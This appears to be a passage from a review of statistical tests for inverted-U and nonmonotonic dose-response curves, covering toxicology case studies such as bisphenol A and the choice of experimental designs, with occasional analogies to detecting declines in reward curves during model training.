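The working-paper version, Lind and Mehlum (2007), also titled *With or Without U?*, applies this test to data on income and inequality from 29 countries. Both b and c were about 2.8 standard errors from zero, which most researchers would have accepted as strong evidence of an inverted U. But the slope at the highest income was only 1.85 standard errors below zero (p = 0.03). The test supports a peak, but the peak's location is very uncertain. Its confidence interval ran from 7.4 to 9.6 on a logarithmic scale, an eightfold range of income, and ended just below the highest observed income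 of about 9.7.

All of this depends on the quadratic being the right formula. The quadratic fitted to log(x) above has a slope of 8 at the low end and −2 at the high end, so with enough data it easily passes the test, even though log(x) never falls. Lind and Mehlum's method also works with other formulas that allow at most one turning point, including the one Breslow fitted to the quinoline counts. A significantly negative toxicity coefficient in that formula would not be enough to show a decline either, because the slope at 1,000 µg also includes the contribution of the rising term.

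### A test that starts from the U shape

Kostyshak (2017), in *Non-Parametric Testing of U-Shaped Relationships*, does not assume a formula for the curve. The null hypothesis is that the relationship is U-shaped or monotonic, so the test looks for evidence against that shape rather than for it. To test for an inverted U, one flips the sign of the response. The test fits a smooth curve to the data and gradually increases the smoothing until the curve changes direction at most once, from falling to rising. If the true curve has that shape, a little smoothing should be enough to remove any extra bumps, so if it takes a lot, the bumps are probably real.

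To judge whether the real data needed unusually heavy smoothing, the test generates artificial data sets. It takes the curve smoothed just enough to remove the extra bumps, adds noise resampled from the real data, and measures how much smoothing each artificial data set needs. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets that need more smoothing than the real data did. Kostyshak notes that this makes the test conservative, meaning it rejects a true null hypothesis less often than its nominal rate.

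A monotonic curve also satisfies the null hypothesis of the first test, so Kostyshak adds a second test, whose null hypothesis is that the curve is monotonic. The results support a U shape if the second test rejects its null hypothesis and the first does not. If neither test rejects, the curve could be U-shaped, monotonic or some other shape that the data are too weak to reveal. This outcome is likely when few points lie past the peak. Kostyshak also notes that flat stretches cause difficulties for tests of this kind, which is a problem for reward curves because they are flattest around their turning point.

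The method can adjust for other variables without assuming a formula for their effects. Kostyshak used it on survey data from 98 countries, in which life satisfaction tends to dip in middle age, and found that financial satisfaction explained much of the dip. A similar analysis could check whether gold reward still falls after adjusting for a variable such as answer length.

### Rank tests for umbrella patterns

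Toxicologists usually have a handful of dose groups with a few measurements each, which is too little data to fit a smooth curve. Rank tests suit such data because they use only the order of the measurements. Statisticians call a rise followed by a fall an umbrella pattern.

The counts below are the third of three replicates from an Ames test of the dye Acid Red 114. *Testing Trend for Count Data with Extra-Poisson Variability* (Astuti and Yanagawa, 2002) reprints the full data. Each plate is paired with every plate at a lower dose, and the last column gives the number of pairs in which the higher dose produced more colonies, with ties counted as half.

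| Acid Red 114 (µg/ml) | Colonies on three plates | Pairs in rising order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23, 22, 14 | – |
| 100 | 27, 23, 21 | 6.5 of 9 |
| 333 | 28, 37, 35 | 18 of 18 |
| 1,000 | 41, 37, 43 | 26.5 of 27 |
| 3,333 | 28, 21, 30 | 15 of 36 |
| 10,000 | 16, 19, 13 | 2 of 45 |

The Jonckheere-Terpstra test, a standard test for a rising trend, adds up the last column. The total is 68 of 135, almost exactly the half expected if the chemical had no effect.

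Mack and Wolfe's umbrella test (1981) counts pairs in rising order up to the peak and pairs in falling order from the peak onward. With the peak at 1,000 µg/ml, 51 of 54 pairs rise and 27 of 27 fall, for a total of 78, far above the 40.5 expected by chance.

That version requires the researcher to know the peak in advance. When the peak is unknown, Mack and Wolfe choose the group whose measurements most often exceed those in the other groups, as *Nonparametric Procedures for Comparing Umbrella Pattern Treatment Effects with a Control* (Chen and Wolfe, 1993) describes. The test statistic then has to exceed a higher threshold to be significant, because choosing the peak from the same data makes the umbrella pattern look stronger than it is.

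Neither version shows that the response falls. The null hypothesis is that all the groups are equal, so a strong enough rise can lead to rejection by itself. Suppose the rising side stayed the same but the three highest doses formed a plateau. About half of the 27 pairs on the falling side would be in falling order by chance, bringing the total to 64.5. That is 2.4 standard deviations above 40.5, so the umbrella would still be significant.

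In *Test Of Homogeneity For Umbrella Alternatives In Dose-Response Relationship For Poisson Variables*, Xiong, Yan and Ji (2003) tested the Acid Red data by calculating a score for each possible peak and using the largest. They found strong evidence of an umbrella (p < 0.00001). But the largest score, 76.20 for a peak at the fourth dose, was only slightly higher than the 75.71 for a peak at dose zero, which means a steady decline. The method uses squared distances between doses, so the 10,000 µg/ml group dominates every score. The p-value is therefore little evidence of a peak, although the data do appear to have one.

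Finding the peak is also harder than detecting that the doses differ. Xiong and colleagues simulated five dose groups with true means of 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 and 2.5, so only one dose lay past the peak. With 80 measurements per group, their test detected a difference every time but identified the correct peak only 74% of the time. When two doses lay on each side of the peak, it identified the correct peak 94% of the time.

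### Tests that set the downturn aside

In an Ames toxicology test, a fall in response at high doses can hide a real effect. Chen (1993), in *Nonparametric Comparisons of Umbrella Pattern Treatment Effects with a Control*, simulated five measurements each for a control and three doses, with true gains over the control of 0.5, 1 and 0 standard deviations. A procedure designed for steadily rising responses found the middle dose better than the control only 10% of the time. A procedure that allowed for a downturn did so 38% of the time when given the peak's location and 28% when it had to estimate it.

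*Recursive Nonparametric Testing for Dose-Response Relationships Subject to Downturns at High-Doses* (Simpson and Margolin, 1986) develops a procedure that removes the downturn before testing for a rise. The procedure compares measurements at the top dose with those at all lower doses. If the top-dose measurement is higher in fewer than half of the pairs, the analyst drops that dose and repeats the comparison with the next one down. For Acid Red 114, this removes 10,000 µg/ml (higher in 2 of 45 pairs) and 3,333 µg/ml (15 of 36), but keeps 1,000 µg/ml (26.5 of 27). A trend test on the remaining four groups then finds 51 of 54 pairs in rising order. After allowing for the selection of doses, the p-value is at most 0.01. A later theoretical analysis, *Nonparametric Testing for Dose-Response Curves Subject to Downturns* (Simpson and Margolin, 1990), confirmed that the ordinary trend test is not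 robust to a downturn and that related tests perform better overall.

Later methods use contrasts, which are weighted differences between group averages. A downturn-protected test calculates contrasts over the full range of doses and again with one or more of the top doses left out. It then compares the largest contrast with a threshold that accounts for how many contrasts there are and how much they overlap. In the Acid Red data, the top dose averages 3.7 colonies fewer than the control, but the 1,000 µg/ml group averages 20.7 more. The protected test can use the second comparison without the analyst deciding beforehand which doses are toxic.

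These methods are a poor fit for reward curves, where people want to find the fall. When no dose has any effect, the Simpson-Margolin procedure still drops the top one about half the time, so dropping a dose does not amount to detecting a decline. That does little harm if the goal is to find mutagens, but a developer who treated a dropped dose as evidence of decline would often stop a harmless run.

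A test for a fall needs the null hypothesis that the response does not fall after the peak, which covers both plateaus and continued rises. The doses that Simpson and Margolin discard then become the essential data. The analyst must also choose the peak using separate data or correct for having searched for it. The Acid Red replicates can provide separate data. In the first two replicates combined, the average count is highest at 1,000 µg/ml. In the third, the higher dose has the lower count in all 27 pairs of counts from different doses at or above 1,000 µg/ml. If those three dose groups were really equal, this would happen with probability 1/1,680. This result is direct evidence of a fall, which the umbrella tests do not provide. For a reward curve, a developer could choose the candidate peak with one set of gold labels and test for a decline with a fresh set.

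A significant decline may not begin right after the chosen peak. Hothorn (2023), in *Tests for strict monotonic trend in bio-medical dose-response relationships*, points out that the highest dose alone can make an ordinary trend test significant, even if the response moves the opposite way at low doses. Likewise, one very poor model at the end of a run could produce a significant decline even if performance was still improving just after the chosen peak.

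### Whether to test at all

When Nelson and Simonsohn proposed the two-lines test, the statistician Andrew Gelman objected on his blog that "does the curve have a U shape?" is usually the wrong question. Researchers typically explain such a curve as the sum of a positive and a negative effect. Gelman thought they should estimate those two effects, and found it less interesting whether the sum changes direction. To describe the overall pattern, he would generally use a flexible curve, perhaps with strong constraints. But when a commenter replied that the location of a maximum can matter in its own right, Gelman agreed, especially for optimization problems.

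Simonsohn argues that a claim about a change of direction should be tested directly. A flexible curve is better for displaying the data, but its shape depends on how much the researcher smooths it, and a U may appear at one level of smoothing but not at another. A test gives a definite answer that other people can check.

The test result still depends on how the researcher models the noise. Nelson and Simonsohn applied their test to a well-known study of competition and innovation and found a highly significant decline at high levels of competition. Gelman's *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025) reanalyzed the same data with four kinds of regression model. Two of them correct for more variation than a Poisson distribution allows, which can change the standard errors used in a significance test.

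Gelman's preferred approach is difficult to apply to reward curves because gold scores, like the water-flea counts, show only the net result of the benefit and the harm. But a p-value is not much help to a developer choosing which saved model to release, because statistical significance depends on the number of labels as well as the size of the decline. The developer needs an estimate of how much performance has fallen, with a confidence interval. A formal test is more useful for a general claim, such as that a certain kind of proxy reward leads to a decline.

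For such a claim, the number of independent runs matters more than the choice of test, because each run is a single experimental unit. All the tests in the table assume independent measurements.

| Test | Other assumptions | Data needed | When few points lie past the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lines | Average slopes on each side describe the curve adequately | Many x values on both sides of the peak | Usually misses the fall, and cannot place the split in the top tenth of the data |
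| Lind-Mehlum | The chosen formula, usually a quadratic, is correct | At least four doses, so that the data can contradict a quadratic | May report a false peak that comes from the shape of the rising side |
| Kostyshak | The true curve is smooth | Many measurements across the whole range | Often rejects neither a U shape nor monotonicity |
| Mack-Wolfe | Dose shifts the measurements without changing their spread | Several groups with a few measurements each | Can be significant because of the rise alone |
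| Simpson-Margolin | As for Mack-Wolfe, with any downturn at the highest doses | Several groups with a few measurements each | Tests for a rise and may discard the points past the peak |
| Downturn-protected contrasts | Roughly normal measurements with similar spread | Several groups with a few measurements each | Still detects a rise, but does not test for a fall |

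## How toxicologists have judged reported turning points

Most published claims of a nonmonotonic curve look weak when toxicologists examine them systematically, usually because the reversal depends on one unusual dose group. Reviewers disagree about how many claims are well supported, and much of that disagreement is about what should count as evidence.

### Six criteria for a reversal

EFSA commissioned one such examination from Claire Beausoleil and colleagues, *Review of non-monotonic dose-responses of substances for human risk assessment* (2016), which More and colleagues summarize. Beausoleil's team searched for studies of food-related substances that reported signs of a nonmonotonic response, and two experts reviewed each data set. The team required at least five dose groups. It found 202 data sets from live animals, 311 from laboratory cultures and nine from people, and could analyze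 179 of the animal data sets and 13 of the laboratory ones.

The team fitted curves with PROAST, a dose-response program that regulators use, and asked six questions about each data set:

1. Could random variation around a flat line explain the apparent reversal?
2. Could random variation around a monotonic curve explain it?
3. Could a single outlying dose group explain it?
4. Is the change in one of the directions smaller than 5%?
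5. Is the curve steeper or shallower than is biologically realistic?
6. Does the curve have more or fewer than two directions?

A data set meets a criterion if the answer is no. The first two criteria use significance tests. For the other four, the reviewers looked at plots of the data with confidence intervals. The second criterion matters most for detecting a turning point, because a curve that only rises can easily meet the first.

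Only 10 of the 179 animal data sets (6%) met all six criteria, and 36 (20%) met five. In most of the 179, the reviewers thought one outlying dose group had probably caused the bend.

The 6% figure doesn't show how common real reversals are. The search could pick up a study just because it used the word "nonmonotonic", and it included one on bisphenol A that had looked for a reversal and found none. But a real reversal can easily fail the third criterion if only one tested dose lies beyond the turning point. The caffeine experiment failed it for this reason. More and colleagues list 16 results that met five or six criteria and had what they thought was a well-defined biological explanation. Eight of these, including results for caffeine and alcohol, had failed the third criterion. Failing it therefore means that the data cannot rule out an outlier. The same is true when a reward curve falls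 only at its last evaluation.

The Endocrine Society (2021), an international association of hormone researchers and physicians, criticized the criteria in comments on a draft of EFSA's opinion. It called the 5% cutoff arbitrary, arguing that a 1–3% change in how much of a hormone binds to its receptors could have large effects. It also objected to judging four of the criteria by eye. The second objection is stronger, because so few data sets passed that judging a few of them differently could have changed the total considerably.

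### Simulating each experiment 10,000 times

Chevillotte and colleagues (2017) tried to make the judgment less subjective. They reanalyzed 122 curves from 28 publications in the same review. For each curve, they simulated the experiment 10,000 times, using the averages and variation in the original data. They then tested each simulation for significant differences between doses and classified its curve as flat, rising, falling, U-shaped, inverted-U or more complex. They used the share of simulated curves with a reversal as the probability that the response was nonmonotonic. In a follow-up paper, the team added four robustness checks, including whether the data confirmed the minimum and maximum.

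More and colleagues applied the method to further experiments, drawing the simulated measurements in two ways. Monte Carlo sampling draws each measurement at random, while Latin hypercube sampling divides the range of possible values into equally likely slices and draws from every slice.

| Measurement and reported shape | Simulated curves with that shape, Monte Carlo | Latin hypercube |
|---|---|---|
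| Human heart rate two hours after atropine and scopolamine (U) | 66% | 99.98% |
| Body weight of newborn rats, bisphenol A (inverted U) | 59% | 46% |
| Sperm count in rats, bisphenol A (U) | 48% | 0% |
| Distance swum by female rats, bisphenol A (U) | 58% | 99.98% |
| Body weight of female mice at 28 days, bisphenol A (inverted U) | 79% | 100% |

The two columns differ so much that the percentages clearly depend on the sampling method as well as the data. Latin hypercube sampling gives simulated groups with nearly the same average every time, which probably explains why most of its results are close to 0% or 100%.

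Neither column gives the probability that the true curve reverses. The simulations start from the observed averages, so a group that was high by chance will also be high in most of the simulated experiments. In two studies of precancerous liver changes in rats, the method gave reversal probabilities of about 77%, but EFSA's experts saw no sign of a reversal. Resampling the gold labels from a single training run has a similar limitation.

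Chevillotte's team advised using the method only after considering whether a reversal is biologically plausible, and set no minimum for the probability.

### A points system that accepts more curves

Lagarde, Beausoleil and colleagues (2015), in *Non-monotonic dose-response relationships and endocrine disruptors*, had judged reported turning points more favorably, using a different method. They found 51 studies reporting 170 nonmonotonic curves for endocrine disruptors (chemicals that interfere with hormones) or natural hormones. They scored 148 of the curves and rated 82 (55%) as moderately to highly plausible. About two-thirds of the curves from laboratory cultures received that rating, compared with about half of those from live animals.

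The scoring system, adapted from one for hormesis, gives up to 16 points for the number of doses that differ significantly from the control. It also gives points for the size of the response, the number of doses below the zero-equivalent point, data that locate that point, and replication. A total above 12 counts as moderate and a total above 20 as high.

This system gives little weight to the reversal itself. If four doses all significantly raised the response to 140% of the control level and the curve then stayed flat, it would earn 16 points for significance and 4 for the size of the response, enough for a "moderate–high" rating without any fall. Lagarde and colleagues scored only curves that others had already called nonmonotonic, but the score does little to check whether those earlier judgments were right. They acknowledge another limitation, that two of the scores depend on the zero-equivalent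 point even though a hormone-related response may reverse without returning to the control level.

The score is one step in a longer procedure. The reviewer first rejects unreliable studies and studies with fewer than three doses plus a control. If the data allow a proper statistical test for a reversal, that test replaces the score. Finally, the reviewer looks for a biological mechanism, preferably one with experimental support.

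Lagarde and colleagues applied the whole procedure to 49 reported curves from ten animal studies of bisphenol A. They could score 43 and rated 20 of those as moderate or better. All 20 came from three studies, and only two of those studies had enough mechanistic evidence to be used in setting safety limits.

One of the two was *Chronic Oral Exposure to Bisphenol A Results in a Nonmonotonic Dose Response* (2011), an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues on breast tumors in mice. The team had evidence that low doses made cells multiply, while high doses also killed cells and so limited tumor growth. More and colleagues left the study out of their assessment because the mice were genetically engineered to develop tumors, and EFSA does not set limits from such animals alone. Another reason was that group sizes varied from 37 to 94 mice. Neither reason has much to do with the shape of the curve.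 More and colleagues also give the doses as 2.5 to 2,500 µg per kilogram of body weight, but these were the amounts per liter of drinking water. The mice consumed about 0.5 to 500 µg/kg per day.

### When the biology explains the reversal

In its 2021 opinion (More et al.), EFSA mainly examined whether the statistically promising reversals made biological sense. It concluded that no statistical method was a "gold standard" and that different methods could disagree. It was most confident in a reversal when it knew of separate processes that could push the response in opposite directions.

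Caffeine stimulates by blocking one type of adenosine receptor, but at high doses it seems to inhibit activity through other targets. Alcohol also makes rodents more active at low doses and less active at high ones. In one rat study, injections of alcohol and of its breakdown product acetaldehyde each produced an inverted U, whereas acetate, a later breakdown product, only reduced movement. Acetate may therefore contribute to the sedation at high doses.

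The heart-rate curve in the table has a similar explanation. Atropine and scopolamine, found in some plants that contaminate food crops, slow the heart at low doses and speed it up at higher ones. EFSA had already dealt with both effects by basing its limit on the highest dose that did not slow the heart.

More and colleagues distinguish between apical effects, which are outcomes in the whole animal such as tumors or changes in behavior, and earlier events such as changes in gene activity or hormone levels. A reversal in an early event may have no harmful consequence. They recommend the following procedure:

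1. Determine where on the dose range the reversal occurs. If it is at the upper end, set the safety limit in the usual way.
2. If it is at the lower end and involves an apical effect, check whether other experiments support it, and investigate further if they do not.
3. If it is at the lower end and involves an earlier event, examine the evidence for the event and whether it leads to harm, ideally through a known sequence of steps.
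4. If that link is uncertain, do more testing, with enough doses at the lower end to show the reversal.

The first step makes sense for regulators, because a limit set from low doses already protects people from whatever happens at high ones. It also means that EFSA's procedure gives the least attention to downturns at high doses, the kind that people optimizing rewards need to detect.

More and colleagues applied this approach to two chemicals in plastics. For the softener DEHP, they found a plausible reversal in testosterone levels after birth. Another early effect of DEHP, on an enzyme that processes testosterone, had met all six of Beausoleil's criteria in newborn male rats. For bisphenol A, they found no clear reversal, partly because the studies contradicted each other. One study reported an inverted U for sperm quality in mice and another reported a U-shaped curve for sperm count in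 rats, but a large later experiment found neither.

### The bisphenol A dispute

That later experiment was part of CLARITY-BPA, a program that combined a standard government toxicity study with measurements by university laboratories. Rats received 2.5, 25, 250, 2,500 or 25,000 µg of bisphenol A per kilogram of body weight per day, starting before birth. Control rats received only the liquid that carried the chemical, and other groups received a synthetic estrogen for comparison. In the long-term part, researchers stopped dosing some rats at 21 days of age and dosed the others until they collected their tissue.

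Montévil, Acevedo and colleagues studied the rats' mammary glands in *A Combined Morphometric and Statistical Approach to Assess Nonmonotonicity* (2020). They developed software to measure the branching ducts and used 91 measurements, without knowing which dose each animal had received. In 21-day-old rats from the long-term study, they found a nonmonotonic response with a break between 25 and 250 µg/kg. A combined analysis of rats aged 90 days and six months confirmed the break. Results from a separate short-term study, which they scored partly by eye, were less clear. No dose of bisphenol A differed significantly from the control at 21 days, and only the lowest did at 90 days.

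To describe the reversal, the team fitted a linear step function, which includes an abrupt jump at a chosen dose. Such a curve is non-monotonic if it rises, drops suddenly and then rises again, although a step alone is monotonic. According to the Health and Environment Alliance's *Questions & Answers* (2020), a campaign group's guide to the study, the team checked the result with a permutation test. This test shuffles the dose labels among the animals many times and counts how often the shuffled data show a pattern as strong as the real one. It fully accounts for a search for the best-fitting jump only if the analyst repeats that search after every shuffle.

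More and colleagues objected that Montévil's team had apparently placed the step where the data already showed a jump, which is incompatible with a formal hypothesis test. They also called the function unusual in biology, although it is common in engineering and finance. The first objection matters much more, because choosing the break from the data raises the same problem as choosing the peak from the data in an umbrella test. A formula can be valid even if it is unfamiliar in the field.

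EFSA repeated this criticism in its full reassessment of bisphenol A, *Re‐evaluation of the risks to public health* (Lambré, Barat Baviera and colleagues, 2023), and reanalyzed nine of the published measurements. Only variation in duct thickness differed significantly among the six dose groups, mainly because of a high average at 25 µg/kg. The p-values for the other eight measurements ranged from 0.058 to 0.43. If bisphenol A had no effect and the nine tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 37% of the time.

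The table combines the main results for duct thickness from EFSA's 2021 and 2023 documents. A spline is a flexible curve made of pieces that join at points called knots.

| Test of variation in duct thickness | p-value |
|---|---|
| Any difference among the six groups | 0.03 |
| Straight line | 0.76 |
| Quadratic | 0.23 |
| Spline with three knots | 0.48 |
| Spline with four knots | 0.03 |

Lambré and colleagues dismissed the four-knot spline as overfitted and concluded that the evidence for a nonmonotonic response was "weak and inconclusive". They thought the high average at 25 µg/kg could equally well be due to chance.

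That conclusion is reasonable, but some of the reanalysis does not support it. Lambré and colleagues also fitted standard PROAST dose-response formulas, which they described as flexible enough to capture a reversal. Every formula they list is monotonic, however, so a poor fit is no evidence against a reversal. A fairer test compares these curves with a model that gives each group its own average. That model has the lowest AIC, at −2.18, compared with −0.46 for a flat line and 1.10 for the best monotonic curve. The AIC weights described earlier favor it over the flat line by 2.4 to 1 and over the best monotonic curve by 5 to 1. This evidence is weak, and even these ratios are uncertain because the output lists nine parameters for the group-average model, when six averages and a measure of variation would need only seven.

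The charge of overfitting also seems too strong. Lambré and colleagues say the four-knot spline follows the change between every pair of dose groups exactly, but by their own figures it accounts for only 73% of the variation between groups. The better reason for caution is that an analyst who tries several curves and emphasizes the significant one will often find a pattern by chance.

The reanalysis examined each measurement separately and did not repeat the combined analysis of the older rats, Montévil's main protection against a chance result. The Endocrine Society had argued in 2021 that EFSA misunderstood the study, because two independent animal tests had replicated the result and the team had described biological processes that could cause it. Using different animals makes the test fairer, but the rats in the combined analysis came from the same long-term study as the 21-day-old rats,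 so an error that affected a whole dose group could appear at every age. A new experiment with more doses around the suspected break would be much more informative than another reanalysis.

### Whether a mechanism is necessary

Part of the dispute is about how much evidence a reversal needs. According to a presentation on Montévil's study posted by the Food Packaging Forum, an organization that follows research on chemicals in packaging, one can accept that a chemical caused a nonmonotonic response without knowing the mechanism if the statistical methods are "pertinent and rigorous". The Endocrine Society thinks it biased to demand more mechanistic detail for these curves than for monotonic ones, and it expects reversals because hormone systems contain feedback loops and several kinds of receptor. *Chemical Effects on Breast Development, Function, and Cancer Risk* goes further and suggests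 that regulators could assume a nonmonotonic response when they interpret tests of estrogen-like chemicals on mammary glands.

Strong statistical evidence should be enough to accept a reversal even if nobody can explain it, but the evidence is rarely strong. In a monotonic trend, all the dose groups support the same conclusion, but a reversal often depends on only one or two groups, and with so few, chance alone often produces one. A known mechanism partly makes up for this weakness by showing that a reversal was already likely. Replication in a new experiment can also make up for it, even without a known mechanism. General knowledge that hormones can cause reversals is less helpful, because it doesn't predict which measurement will reverse or at what dose.

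### Whether regulators miss reversals at low doses

Regulators usually look for the highest tested dose that causes no observed harm and divide it by a safety factor to set a limit for people. Few studies test doses near that limit. Hill, Myers and Vandenberg argued in a 2018 commentary that nonmonotonic curves occur in this untested region, sometimes below the official limit. If they are right, finding no harm at a high dose would not guarantee that a lower dose is safe. According to the Endocrine Society, the European Food Safety Authority's draft opinion discussed only two of the commentary's six examples.

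In a 2013 draft evaluation of chemicals that affect estrogen, androgen and thyroid hormones, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accepted that nonmonotonic curves occur but considered them uncommon for harmful outcomes in whole animals. It thought its existing tests were unlikely to miss a hazard because of them. A National Research Council committee reviewed the draft in 2014 and found that the agency had not consistently applied clear methods for selecting studies, judging their quality and identifying nonmonotonic curves. This made it hard to tell whether the evidence supported the agency's conclusions. The committee did not do its own survey, so its criticism doesn't show that the EPA was wrong about how common such curves are.

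Both sides can cite CLARITY-BPA, a research program on bisphenol A in rats. Its main study found significantly more malignant mammary tumors at the lowest dose, 2.5 µg/kg, in rats whose dosing stopped at 21 days. Montévil's team saw this as consistent with its own finding of larger effects at low doses. Lambré and colleagues considered all the studies of bisphenol A and mammary tissue, found the results inconsistent, and rated an effect on the tissue "as likely as not".

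A chemical can be harmful at very low doses without having a nonmonotonic curve. Lambré and colleagues rejected Montévil's claim but still cut the tolerable daily intake of bisphenol A 20,000-fold, from 4 micrograms to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, based on a change in immune cells in mice. The Endocrine Society supported setting a new limit. In March 2024, more than 40 scientists led by Frederick vom Saal also endorsed EFSA's assessment, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *Scientists support EFSA’s revised risk assessment on BPA, commentary*.

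Others read the low-dose results differently. Exponent, a consulting firm, describes a later analysis of the main CLARITY study that found no convincing harm even at the top dose of 25,000 µg/kg per day. The plastics industry had submitted an earlier Exponent report on the same study to EFSA. The later analysis relies more on whether effects progress and agree with each other than on whether a single group differs significantly from the control. By that standard, a tumor increase at only the lowest dose is probably due to chance, but researchers who expect nonmonotonic responses see it as a possible warning.

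## Choosing doses and group sizes in toxicology

The choice of doses limits what an experiment can detect, and toxicologists usually choose doses for purposes other than finding bends in the dose-response curve.

### What the conventional design misses

Toxicologists usually use a control group and three dose groups. They then either look for the highest dose without significant harm or fit a curve and calculate a benchmark dose, the dose that causes a small specified change, such as 5%. Slob, Moerbeek and colleagues (2005), in *A Statistical Evaluation of Toxicity Study Designs*, examined whether a design meant for the first method also suits the second.

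Such a design can miss the peak in the linear-logistic curve for the water fleas. The number of young rises from 22 in the controls to about 35 at a dose of 4.4, then falls back to 22 at 8.2. Doses of 10, 20 and 40 would give averages of about 14, 2 and 0, which look like a simple decline. Doses of 0.8, 8 and 80 would give about 25, 23 and 0, which most people would read as no effect up to a dose of 8 and severe harm somewhere above it.

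Some programs test more doses but still keep them high. According to *Hormesis: A Conversation with a Critic* (Calabrese, 2009), short studies by the US National Toxicology Program usually have five doses and a control, but are not designed to detect effects at or below the highest harmless dose. Calabrese still reports evidence of hormesis in 128 of 409 growth curves from these studies, though the evidence was weak for 98 of the 128. Tests for birth defects have the same limitation. According to *The concept of hormesis in developmental toxicology*, they use doses far above human exposure in a limited number of litters.

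Timing can also hide a bend in the dose-response curve. *How does hormesis impact biology, toxicology, and medicine?* points out that stimulation may appear at a different time from toxicity, so an experimenter who measures only once may miss the stimulation even at the right dose.

Even when an experiment detects a bend in the dose-response curve, the usual analysis sometimes discards it. In simulations by Slob and colleagues, a significant effect at one dose was sometimes followed by a nonsignificant one at a higher dose. They note that toxicologists often dismiss such a result as a coincidence and conclude that the substance had no effect. That conclusion was wrong in their simulations, where every true curve rose steadily, and it would also be wrong for an inverted U.

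### More doses or more animals per dose

With a fixed number of animals, adding dose groups makes each group smaller. Slob and colleagues simulated experiments with about 80 animals in four, five or six groups. When they placed the doses according to the true size of the effect, the number of groups made little difference to the estimated benchmark dose.

Real experimenters don't know the curve in advance, which makes using four groups riskier. With one S-shaped curve, some designs put three of the four groups on the flat part at the bottom, and the fitted curve was wrong in every simulated experiment. Using more groups makes such poor placement less likely. But when individual animals varied a lot, spreading them over more groups made the analysis more likely to find no effect. With only 20 animals, this happened in up to about 30% of the simulations. Slob and colleagues suggest six groups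 as a compromise.

More groups also protect against errors that affect a whole group. Animals on the same dose may share a cage or a feeding time, and any effect this has will shift the group's average however many animals it contains. This may be one reason why so many of the reversals that EFSA's reviewers examined depended on a single odd group. An experimenter can test for such effects by splitting each dose group into several subgroups with separate cages and feeding times.

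### Optimal design

Optimal design theory treats the choice of doses as a mathematical problem. A design is a list of doses and the share of observations made at each. The best design gives the most precise estimate of a chosen quantity for a given number of observations.

The simplest case is a straight-line relationship between dose and response. Suppose doses run from 0 to 1 and single measurements have variance σ². With N animals, each measured once, the variance of the estimated slope is σ²/(N × V), where V is the variance of the doses. Putting half of the animals at each end gives V = 0.25, while five equal, evenly spaced groups give V = 0.125. The five-group design therefore needs twice as many animals for the same precision (an efficiency of 50%). But the two-dose design is best only if the relationship is straight, and two doses provide no way to check that.

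For a curve with several parameters, let f(d) be the list of amounts by which the predicted response at dose d changes when each parameter increases slightly. If a share wᵢ of the observations is at dose dᵢ, the information matrix is

M = Σ wᵢ f(dᵢ) f(dᵢ)ᵀ.

The inverse of M, multiplied by σ²/N, gives the approximate variances and covariances of the parameter estimates. A D-optimal design maximizes the determinant of M, which minimizes the volume of the joint confidence region for all the parameters. A c-optimal design instead minimizes the variance of the estimate of one quantity, such as the slope at dose zero.

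Casero-Alonso and colleagues calculated the best designs for the extended Gompertz curve fitted to the water flea data. They compared these with the actual experiment, which had groups of equal size at doses of 0, 1.56, 3.12, 6.25 and 12.5.

| Quantity to estimate | Best doses, with shares of the animals | Efficiency of five equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| All four parameters | 0, 3.01, 8.56 and 12.5 (25% each) | 82% |
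| Slope at dose zero (the test for hormesis) | 0 (35.5%), 2.71 (44.1%), 8.92 (14.8%), 12.5 (5.5%) | 51% |
| Zero-equivalent point | 0 and 9.71 (50% each) | 37% |

The five-group design estimates the whole curve well, but it needs about twice as many animals as the best design does to detect hormesis, and 2.7 times as many to locate the zero-equivalent point.

The unequal shares for the slope at dose zero have a simple explanation. With these four doses, the estimated slope is approximately

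0.77 × (average at 2.71) − 0.61 × (average at 0) − 0.26 × (average at 8.92) + 0.10 × (average at 12.5).

The first two terms mostly measure the rise from the control to the lowest dose, and the other two correct for the curve's bend. An error in a heavily weighted average shifts the slope estimate more, so the best design assigns animals in proportion to the weights. Assuming a standard deviation of 5 young per water flea, this design with 50 animals would estimate the true slope of 5 with a standard error of 1.2, compared with 1.7 for five equal groups.

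The best design for estimating the zero-equivalent point compares the control with the one dose at which the response should equal the control's. If the guess at that dose is right, the two averages will be equal, but they would also be equal if the substance had no effect at any dose. The design is efficient only because it assumes the shape of the rest of the curve.

Casero-Alonso and colleagues didn't calculate a design for the turning point, but their method applies to it too. With the same 50 animals, five equal groups would give a standard error of about 0.68 for the Gompertz turning point of 4.5. Putting 6%, 32%, 50% and 12% of the animals at doses of 0, 2.71, 8.92 and 12.5 would reduce it to about 0.38. Equal groups would need more than three times as many animals to match that. The doses are the same as in the test for hormesis, but 62% of the animals are now well past the peak instead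 of 20%, and the control group hardly matters.

### When the guess is wrong

Calculating an optimal design for a curve like this requires guessing the curve that the experiment is meant to estimate. The next table gives efficiencies for detecting hormesis when the true curve is linear-logistic. The last column is for a design that Casero-Alonso and colleagues optimized for t₃ = 8 and t₄ = 4, the parameters that control where and how abruptly harm sets in.

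| True t₃ and t₄ | True zero-equivalent point | Five equal groups | Design optimized for 8 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 4 | 8.2 | 54% | 100% |
| 7 and 4 | 5.8 | 61% | 34% |
| 9 and 4 | 11.4 | 38% | 79% |
| 8 and 3.6 | 11.3 | 44% | 89% |
| 8 and 4.4 | 6.4 | 61% | 60% |

If the harm sets in earlier than expected, the "optimal" design can be much worse than five equal groups. Designing for the wrong formula can be even worse. When the true curve was linear-logistic with t₃ = 7 and t₄ = 4, designs optimized for the Gompertz formula had efficiencies of 10–13%, so an experimenter would need eight to ten times as many animals as with the right design.

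One remedy is a maximin design, for which the experimenter lists the curves that seem possible and chooses the design with the highest worst-case efficiency across them. Between the two designs in the table, this rule would select the five equal groups, whose worst efficiency is 38%, compared with 34% for the optimized design. A Bayesian design maximizes average efficiency, with more probable curves given more weight. If the curves are weighted equally, the optimized design averages 72% and the five equal groups average 52%. The maximin rule suits someone who needs to avoid a failed experiment, although an unlikely curve can strongly affect which design it selects.

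In practice, a computer searches over all possible designs, not just two. *Optimal experimental design strategies for detecting hormesis* applies the maximin method to several aims and several models at once. For a study of birth defects, its optimal designs in many situations did much better than the design the study actually used.

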